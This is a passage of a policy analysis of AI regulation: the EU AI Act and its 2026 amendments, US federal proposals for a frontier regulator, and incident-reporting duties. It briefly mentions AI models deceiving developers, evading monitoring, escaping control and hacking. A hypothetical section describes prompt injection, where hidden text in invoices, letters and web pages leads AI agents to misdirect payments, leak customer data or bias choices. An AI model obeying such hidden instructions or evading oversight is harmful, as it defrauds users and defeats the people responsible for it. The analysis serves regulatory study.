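| A product from the same company or corporate group as the model | The AI Office, with exceptions | 75 |
| AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office | 75 |
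| High-risk AI that a bank or insurer supplies or uses for its financial services | The national financial supervisor | 74 |
| High-risk AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Normally the national authority for that product | 74 |
| Most other products built on another company's model | National authorities | 74 |

Suppose an American developer uses its own model to build a program that ranks job applicants, and sells the program to European employers. The AI Office supervises both the program and the model. If a Spanish start-up builds a similar program on the same model, a Spanish authority supervises the program and the AI Office supervises only the model. Employers that use either program answer to national authorities.

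Having one authority oversee both a model and a product made by the same company is fairly sensible, because that authority can trace a fault in the product back to its source. The European Commission's text of *Article 75* makes exceptions for medical devices, critical infrastructure, courts, policing, border control and much of finance. It leaves products in these fields to the national authorities that know them, even when the same company made the model and the product.

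When the model and the product come from different companies, the Act depends on authorities helping each other. If the Spanish authority is investigating the start-up's program and cannot get the information it needs about the model, despite making every appropriate effort, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must then supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days, and can use its own powers to obtain it. This procedure addresses the "no reach" gap more directly than any other arrangement described so far, but it applies only to investigations of high-risk systems.

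*Article 88* (activeMind.legal) also lets national authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over models where this is necessary and proportionate to help with their own tasks. If they have suspicions about a product that the AI Office supervises, they can ask the Office to investigate, and it has up to four months to say whether it will act. It can refuse but must give reasons. This duty is modest, but it is more than a British regulator owes the other members of the DRCF.

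Authorities have several other duties to share information across fields. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 74*, national authorities must tell competition authorities once a year about anything that may interest them. An annual report would be slow for a problem such as pricing agents, which a shop can reconfigure in an afternoon. Authorities that supervise certain banks should pass relevant findings to the European Central Bank without delay. Authorities may also propose joint investigations of high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in two or more countries, and the AI Office helps coordinate them.

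Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have their own way to get information about AI systems. If an equality body suspects that a recruitment program discriminates against older applicants, it can ask the supervising authority for the documents it needs, and that authority must obtain them from the company if necessary. But the equality body first has to find out that the program exists and which authority supervises it.

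### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Part of this division dates only from 27 July, when the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, came into force. The earlier text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, gave the AI Office power to supervise products from the company that developed the model. The Omnibus made that power exclusive, extended it to products from the same corporate group, and added AI within very large platforms and search engines.

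The exceptions that leave some products with national authorities are also new, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

In the UK, Ofcom could investigate the sexual images that Grok made on X but not those that people made privately in the separate Grok app. In the EU, the AI Office now supervises Grok on X because X is a very large platform, and the app because xAI makes both the app and the model. It can therefore apply the ban on sexual images to both versions.

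The AI Office also gained stronger powers over products. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover if the company does not cooperate. If a company under investigation offers to change its conduct, the AI Office can make the promise binding and fine the company for breaking it. Meta's monitoring scheme for Muse in Britain is not backed by a binding commitment or fines of this kind.

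At the same time, the Omnibus delayed much of what national authorities are supposed to enforce. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Technical standards and many national authorities were late, so under the old dates companies would have had duties that nobody had fully explained. Countries also got an extra year, until August 2027, to set up sandboxes. Companies whose image, text or audio generators were already on the market got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to the output.

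The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for models. For the next year, the AI Office can question a developer about its model's systemic risks, but the Spanish authority cannot enforce the high-risk duties on the program that ranks applicants. The 30-day procedure for getting information about the model will have little practical use until those duties apply.

A supplier of a high-risk product and the developer of its underlying model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier needs to comply. In a less noticed change, the Omnibus added fines for companies that break this rule. Without the rule, the start-up behind the symptom checker might have little bargaining power against a large developer. Like the other duties for high-risk AI in medical devices, this one will not apply to the start-up until 2028.

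In some respects the Omnibus made the Act less horizontal. It moved the regulation of AI in machinery largely to machinery law, which will have to adopt matching requirements. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where other product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that companies can skip the duplicate duties. These changes should save some unnecessary paperwork, but two products using the same model may again be subject to different rules.

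### The AI Office's first months with its new powers

The developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year the AI Office received information from developers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues about how they assess and reduce risks. It intends to continue and perhaps intensify these talks, and to use its formal powers only where they are not enough.

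*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes the preparations for enforcement. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which can alert the Commission to a model that may pose a systemic risk, has held its first meeting. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. It has also opened a complaint form for the public and a secure channel for whistleblowers.

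The Commission has reported no fine, order or formal decision against a model developer for this period. Four months would be quick for any of these, since the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine. Ofcom had not reached a provisional finding on X after nine months. But outsiders can't easily judge whether the dialogues have achieved anything, because the Commission has not described a specific change that a developer made as a result.

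Another new channel could matter more for the faulty update. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites companies that build products on a model to complain if they think its developer has broken the rules. If the bank, the clinic's supplier, the telecoms company and the shop all complained about the same model, their complaints would reach the same office. None of the British arrangements would bring them together. However, the companies would have to suspect that the developer had breached its duties, not just be unhappy with the model.

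The AI Office may be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus now requires "adequate resources" for the office but sets no figure, leaving the decision to the EU's normal budget procedure. The office also has more products to supervise now. A shortage of engineers could leave it, like AIG's supervisor, with legal authority but too little expertise.

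### What the Act still misses

Thousands of clinics and shops might use a small model trained with 10²⁴ operations because it costs a tenth as much as the best models. Such a model is well below the threshold for systemic risk, so its developer must document it but need not test it for dangers, reduce them or report incidents to the AI Office.

The Commission could designate this model because of its reach, which a computing threshold does not take into account. This power is useful, but the Commission would first have to notice the model and then justify the decision. The Commission is also reviewing the threshold. Raising it would free some developers whose models are no longer close to the frontier from these duties, but it would also exempt a larger number of widely used models unless the Commission designated them individually.

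For a larger model, the obstacle is the definition of systemic risk, which requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The faulty update can spread through many products and may well harm public health, but leaving out exceptions is hardly specific to those capabilities, since weaker models do it too. One could argue that the danger comes from the model's capabilities, since hospitals would not let a less capable model summarise long records. That reading is plausible, but nobody has tested it in a decision or in court. The case of the lenders who all reject the same creditworthy applicants raises the same question.

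The rules for products don't fill this gap. The telecoms company's assistant and the shop's assistant are probably not high-risk, so the main duty is to tell customers they are talking to AI. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. But if OpenAI does not intend ChatGPT for a high-risk purpose, the office has few product rules to enforce when the chatbot gives bad medical advice.

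Other EU laws cover part of what the AI Act does not, and regulators' responsibilities overlap as a result. The Act leaves data protection law in place, so national data protection authorities can still question a developer about personal data. Platform law also still applies, so the AI Office, the Irish Data Protection Commission and the European Commission officials who enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA) could all take an interest in images like Grok's.

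The Omnibus is meant to put these in order. For AI within a very large platform, the starting point is the risk assessment and audit that the DSA already requires, but the AI Office can still investigate afterwards. The authorities should exchange views and take each other's fines into account, so that a company does not pay twice for the same conduct.

According to the Omnibus's preamble, however, officials may use information obtained under one of these two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If X gave the Commission's DSA officials a document about Grok's safeguards, the AI Office would need X's consent to use it. Companies have a fair claim to know why an authority wants their documents, and they may answer more openly if they know. But this rule makes it harder to recognise a fault that appears in several fields, even when the officials who hold the evidence all work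 for the Commission.

### Regulating the model, its uses or the company

Some critics think that the EU was wrong to target models at all. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* argues that one set of rules can sensibly cover older AI, which mostly helped people make decisions about loans, jobs or tenancies, because these uses raise similar concerns, such as discrimination and the right to an explanation. The uses of a general-purpose model have no common concern that a single safety goal could cover. For example, a children's story may be unsuitable, while computer code may be insecure.

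A regulator that nevertheless targets the model has to base its rules on something that all the model's uses share. Usually that leaves only technical properties, such as the model's size or the computing used to train it, which are easy to measure but reveal little about any particular harm. The resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The paper recommends regulating uses and their effects, relying on technical measures sparingly, and considering the whole chain of events that leads to a harm, including safeguards unrelated to AI.

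Broad tests of reasoning or language do not solve the problem, because a model's score on them may be a poor predictor of how well it handles a clinic's records.

This argument is strong against expecting the AI Office to certify that a model is safe for every use. It is weaker in the case of the faulty update, because the tendency to leave out exceptions is a property of the model and appears in product after product. How much harm it does depends on the use, but the developer has to fix it.

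In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also criticize computing thresholds, but they propose regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced AI. A company's duties might begin once it spends a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. They point to finance and insurance, where American law often regulates the firm because its products change too quickly to regulate individually.

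Their best evidence against thresholds comes from California. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the governor vetoed it. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI had released o1, which gained much of its ability from spending more time on each question rather than from a much larger training run. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models, but it also counts only the operations used in training.

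Counting the operations is also harder than it looks. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing it used to produce artificial training data, or a failed run that it had to restart. They also consider a model that keeps learning after release, so its training never quite ends. Regulators could settle each question, but developers would have a reason to arrange their work to stay just below the threshold.

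Ball and Ramakrishnan also criticise rules based on use because they fall first on the hospital or employer that wants to use a model, which may decide that compliance is too much trouble. More importantly, such rules may come too late for some frontier risks. A model that develops a tendency to deceive people will probably do so during training, before anyone has put it to a use that a regulator could classify. A thief could also steal a model that its developer never sold, and an employee could sabotage the developer's safety systems.

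The hacking by unreleased models that helped prompt the FTC's subpoenas in October makes this objection harder to dismiss, because a medicines regulator or a bank supervisor would have had no product to examine. Hacking is already illegal and security law can protect the companies' computers, as defenders of use-based rules could reply, but those laws don't generally require a developer to check beforehand whether a model tends to hack.

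Spending is also an imperfect trigger, because a small company that releases a cheap and popular model might spend too little to qualify. The clinics and shops that use the model would then be no better protected than under the EU's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan designed their proposal for frontier risks and accept that other uses of AI may need their own laws.

The EU's approach is less purely model-based than its critics suggest, because although the model triggers the duties, the company must carry them out and faces fines based on its turnover. According to Prighter's *Article 55*, developers must assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Yet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Commission considers that internal use can bring a model under the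 Act if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that keeps a powerful model only for its own research may still fall outside the Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would cover that developer, because its spending would already have brought the whole company under supervision.

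## The United States and its proposals for a frontier AI regulator

No American agency has the powers over general-purpose models that the EU's AI Office has. Federal agencies such as the FDA, the FTC and the banking regulators apply older statutes, each in its own field, and Congress has never given one agency authority over frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. In 2026, members of Congress, AI companies and scholars proposed ways to change this. Most of their proposals deal with frontier risks, so they would do little about a model that leaves out exceptions.

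### What the federal government can do now

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used existing export control law to make Anthropic switch off Fable 5, a model the company had just released (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). The White House then pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

The government acted fast, but export control law exists mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. It would be poorly suited to a model that gives American doctors incomplete summaries. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules.

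The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing frontier models than any other federal body, but it cannot block them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It evaluates advanced models before release, helps develop standards and assesses the abilities of foreign rivals' models.

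CAISI also depends on the companies' cooperation. In their Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain that developers grant outside evaluators access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. If CAISI found a serious fault, it could tell the developer but not order a repair. A non-disclosure agreement might also make it harder for CAISI to warn the FDA or a banking regulator when firms they oversee use the same model.

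States have gone further. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the biggest frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, as Ramzanali and Lenhart note. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. These laws mainly address catastrophes, so the bank's customers and the clinic's patients would have to rely on other state laws, such as consumer protection laws.

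### The attempt to override state laws

AI companies would rather follow one national rule than many state ones, and Republicans in Congress have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, Republicans were circulating similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court.

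The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move of this kind since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's argument is strong against an executive order alone, because an order cannot repeal a state law. Congress could override state laws by statute, within its constitutional powers.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little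 about the dangers of advanced AI.

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but that none had reached a full House vote. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next one. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the Democrats' gains in November's elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

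### Four proposals side by side

The table compares the four main proposals of 2026. One would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | FINRA-style body | New expert agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who regulates | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department, using outside evaluators | An industry-funded body under a federal supervisor | A new federal agency |
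| Entry conditions | A published risk report; a licensed evaluator for the largest developers | Periodic checks by registered evaluators | Tests before release, voluntary at first | Rules on safety testing and transparency |
| Power to block a model | The commerce secretary, for limited periods | The government, if it convinces a court | The body, once its tests become compulsory | Would depend on the statute |
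| Sector agencies | Keep their powers, except over imminent catastrophic risk | Draft deals with catastrophic risks, not sector harms | Body would test for dangerous capabilities, not sector harms | Would share or lose some work on competition and data |
| State law | Overrides state rules for developers on catastrophic risk | Overrides some state AI laws | Supporters want a national standard | Would depend on the statute |

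### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the main AI safety bill before Congress. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four other members, and the six sponsors include three from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It grew out of their June draft, and Rep. Obernolte's office presents it as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. In August another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

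Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The duties then increase with the developer's size:

- Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents to the under secretary.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a public plan for managing catastrophic risks and an annual audit.
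- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also have to hire a licensed private evaluator for continuing assessment.

The bill therefore combines a computing threshold with the kind of spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour.

If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. Provisional orders would last up to 45 days and final orders up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and later go to court, and the penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day. This procedure is a clear improvement on what happened in June, because the secretary would have to state the basis for each order and notify Congress.

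The bill defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The model must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. If the faulty update led to serious injuries to 60 patients in 60 clinics, that would probably not count as a single incident, and it would involve none of the listed kinds of conduct, so the secretary could not act.

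The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. The bill would therefore not cover a cheap model that thousands of clinics use, whereas the European Commission could designate such a model because of its reach.

The bill also does little to connect the sector agencies. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports, but it gives the FDA and the banking regulators no such right. Federal officials, including the president, could limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. The FDA could still act against an unapproved medical device. But if a banking regulator told banks to drop a model because it might enable a catastrophic cyberattack, the developer could argue that the regulator had broken the emergency-order rule.

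The provision on state law has no time limit, unlike the three-year override in the June draft. States could no longer impose their own rules on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. They would keep generally applicable laws, laws protecting children and most rules on how people use AI. Eight states' consumer protection suit against OpenAI could therefore probably continue.

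The ban on state reporting rules covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and its examples include a material failure of a safety measure. Read literally, this is broader than the list of incidents that developers would have to report to the federal government. A state might therefore be unable to require developers to report an ordinary fault like the faulty update, even though no federal rule would require it either. The provision's heading refers to frontier AI, so a court might read the ban more narrowly.

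### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls (Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026)).

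Under Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically check developers and their models. Developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers would also hire the evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, but that bill requires evaluators to have a licence. The under secretary could grant a licence only to an evaluator that had shown its independence from the industry, and could later revoke it.

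The government would also have to convince a court before it could block a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 without first going to court, which supports this argument.

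One argument for involving a court is that it would protect developers from a government that wanted to punish a company or help its rival. Anthropic, the target of June's controls, had good reason to want that protection and clearly stood to benefit from it. The company said the draft reflected policies it had advocated since June. After the backlash, it admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

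### How FINRA works

FINRA is what Americans call a self-regulatory organisation. Firms that buy and sell securities for the public generally have to join and fund it. It writes rules for them, examines them, and can fine or expel them. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can change them. A firm can appeal FINRA's decisions to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

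Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI on 14 July. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of release in the United States. A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House was reviewing the plan after technology leaders complained about the government's improvised restrictions, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

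Thomas thinks an industry body could write technical rules faster than an agency and pay engineers the roughly $1 million a year they can earn elsewhere. Congress has used similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas also argues that a private board would be more independent than an agency, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but could not dismiss the board.

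### What the comparison with FINRA leaves out

FINRA enforces federal securities law, which Congress and the SEC have built up over nearly a century. An AI body would have no comparable law to enforce unless Congress wrote one. Even with that law to enforce, the securities industry's own regulators needed closer supervision. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, recounts that Congress expanded the SEC's authority over them in 1975 after gaps in their performance became apparent. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote the campaign group Better Markets, which sees "little evidence" that FINRA adequately polices brokers today.

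A larger difference is that brokers all do roughly the same kind of business, so FINRA and the SEC can both recognize when one cheats an investor. A general-purpose model can fail in a clinic or a shop, where the SEC has no expertise. Thomas notes that the SEC also lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to test models for cyber or biological threats. The AI body's members would be developers, so it would not cover the banks and clinics that use their models. Even within finance, FINRA covers brokers but not banks, which other regulators oversee.

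A frontier AI regulator would suit frontier risks better, because help with a biological weapon is dangerous whichever company's product provides it. But tests for dangerous capabilities would probably miss a model's tendency to leave out early-repayment charges when describing loans.

The FINRA model also has constitutional problems. The Cato Institute cites a federal appeals court's finding that FINRA likely could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. If courts treated an AI body the same way, it might need a government agency's approval before it could keep a model off the market, which would slow it down. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) objects more fundamentally that FINRA exercises government power without officers appointed as the Constitution requires.

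### Conditions for a body that people could trust

Nguyen and colleagues think a FINRA-style body could be reasonable if its designers first solve several problems, including how to fund it. Credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose debt they rated, and their ratings lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore let AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but not for the process that defines "safe". Public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations.

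Developers would have to commit funding and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The body would need rules for handling classified findings from the start, because test results that show how a model can attack a power station are dangerous information. It would also need to offer evaluators stable careers, so that they do not treat the job as a step towards working for a developer.

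Nguyen and colleagues set two further conditions that bear on faults that cross sectors. They want the body to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model at one moment. A 30-day check before release would do little to catch the faulty update if the fault arrived six months later. They also want seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protected funding to study effects on matters such as privacy. A body that looked only for catastrophes would miss much of what worries the public. However, their article gives no specific role to the FDA or the banking regulators, the agencies most likely to recognise a bad medical summary or a misleading mortgage answer.

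### Where the company leaders agree

Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published plans within five weeks of one another. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that all three want independent testing before release and a single body that sets standards and can restrict dangerous models. They also want the United States to lead, and would regulate only the most powerful models.

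The proposals differ on the government's role. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a model's release, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft. Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body under federal supervision. Altman praised Hassabis's idea, and OpenAI's own policy paper proposes building on CAISI's expertise. Anthropic's October draft looks milder than Amodei's comparison suggests, because the FAA can ground an aircraft by emergency order without first getting a court's approval.

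The agreement is evidence that large developers can accept some regulation. It also suits them, since rules for a few frontier models would not cover most of their everyday products. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

### A broader expert agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart object that these proposals are too narrow. They compare the government's approach to software that programmers keep patching until they can hardly change it. The United States never properly regulated data brokers, cloud computing, search engines or app stores, and AI companies now build on all of them. Laws for a few frontier developers "may be necessary today", they write, but would leave these wider problems in place.

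They would have Congress set up a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect people's data. Such an agency could plausibly deal with a fault that is widespread but not catastrophic. It could also examine whether many lenders depend on one model, which the FRONTIER Act would not cover. But its broad mandate would overlap with those of existing agencies. Congress would have to decide whether the new agency or the FDA takes charge when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, and whether the FTC keeps its work on privacy and competition. Thomas calls a new agency the hardest option to get through Congress and thinks it could take years to set up.

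### The case for existing agencies

According to Lawfare, 80% of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if that slows progress. Public support for regulation does not show whether a new regulator is the best way to do it, and there are serious reasons to rely on existing agencies.

Existing regulators know their fields. FDA staff, for example, can judge whether a drug interaction is dangerous, and an AI office could not easily replace them. Yet the FDA has done little about general chatbots, and the banking agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance this year. The FTC is the best example for defenders of existing law, since its subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic show that it can question developers directly. But its study of chatbots and children is not due until 2027. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that FTC penalties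 are little more than a "budget line" for the largest companies. It contrasts them with the FDA's power to keep drugs off the market until it approves them.

A new regulator may also be slow. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing evaluators. The largest developers would have a year from the first licence to hire an evaluator, whose first report could take another six months. Even if the government licensed an evaluator on the day the rules appeared, that report might arrive two years after the bill became law. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues for an industry body partly because frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. An industry body would help with speed but increase the risk of capture, because the companies would supply much of its expertise. Existing agencies have also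 been slow, except for the Commerce Department in June.

Early rules could also lock in the wrong target. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold has the same weakness that OpenAI's o1 exposed in California's SB 1047. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the science of testing frontier models is not settled. That is a good reason to let an agency both tighten and loosen the rules, which the FRONTIER Act's thresholds do not allow. It is less of a reason to wait, because developers are already changing the models that banks and clinics use.

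Congress could also keep the sector agencies in charge and give them better access to developers. For example, the FDA could ask CAISI to test the model behind a faulty medical product, and the developer would have to cooperate. National authorities in the EU can already make a similar request to the AI Office about high-risk systems. The FRONTIER Act has no such procedure, although it would create an office in the Commerce Department that could handle such requests.

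## One hypothetical failure traced through four legal systems

There is no well-documented case of one faulty model causing harm in four sectors at once, so the incident in this section is invented. In February 2027 a Californian developer updates a model that thousands of companies in Britain, South Korea, the EU and the United States build into their products. The new version follows instructions hidden in the documents it reads, such as white text on a white page, which a person would not notice. AI models are already known to be vulnerable to such attacks, called "prompt injection", but the invented update makes one popular model much worse at resisting them.

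Fraudsters send companies invoices with hidden text that leads a bank's AI agent to pay the money into the fraudsters' account. A clinic's assistant sorts referral letters by urgency, but it marks every letter from one hospital as routine because the hospital's template still contains invisible text telling an old scheduling program to do so. A telecoms customer uploads a bill with a hidden request for other customers' details, and the chatbot supplies them. An online seller hides a line in its product page telling shopping agents to choose its toaster.

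None of these four companies built the model. To make legal coverage as likely as possible, this example assumes that training took more than 10²⁶ operations, that the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million, and that the model meets South Korea's further tests for high-performance models. The model is then large enough for every frontier-model law discussed here.

### 1,600 reports and no investigation

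Suppose that in each country the regulators for finance, health, communications and shopping each receive 400 reports, and that each opens an investigation at 500. None of them investigates, although each country has 1,600 reports in total. Real regulators also have to choose which complaints to pursue, though they don't use a fixed number and would treat a delayed heart patient as more urgent than a faulty toaster.

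Adding up the 1,600 reports would not be enough, because four regulators that each act at 500 reports have a combined threshold of 2,000. The total is alarming only because the reports have the same cause. If somebody could trace about 31% of them to the model, there would be 500 reports about a single fault. The most useful thing a report could contain is therefore the name of the underlying model, which the customer usually doesn't know.

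Harm can also be too scattered for any one company to report. If forty banks each misdirect ten payments, the combined problem is serious, but each bank may reasonably treat its own ten as a minor incident.

### What companies have to report

The table lists the main real duties. Some depend on harm to people, and others on a breach of security or the loss of personal data.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who receives it |
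|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Supplier of a high-risk system | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | National market surveillance authority |
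| California's SB 53, section 22757.13 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, section 1422 (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developer | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority |
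| South Korea's Network Act, Article 48-3 | Online service provider | Hacking and similar intrusions | 24 hours | Science ministry or its internet security agency |
| South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, Article 34 | Organisation that handles the data | Leaks that affect at least 1,000 people, involve sensitive data or result from an intrusion | 72 hours | Privacy regulator or the internet security agency |
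| UK Payment Services Regulations 2017, regulation 99 | Bank or payment firm | Major operational or security incidents | Without undue delay; the FCA expects a first report within 4 hours | FCA |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as amended | Maker of a medical device | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat | MHRA |
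| UK GDPR, Article 33 | Organisation that controls the data | Personal data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | ICO |
| UK Communications Act 2003, section 105K | Telecoms provider | Security compromises with a significant effect on a network or service | As soon as reasonably practicable | Ofcom |

British shops have no comparable duty to report to the CMA. The table omits South Korea's AI Basic Act because the Act does not require reports of individual incidents.

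Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to a death, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Code of Practice gives developers 2 days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harm.

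The American definition is narrower. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The thresholds are the same as in the federal FRONTIER bill (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage).
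- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

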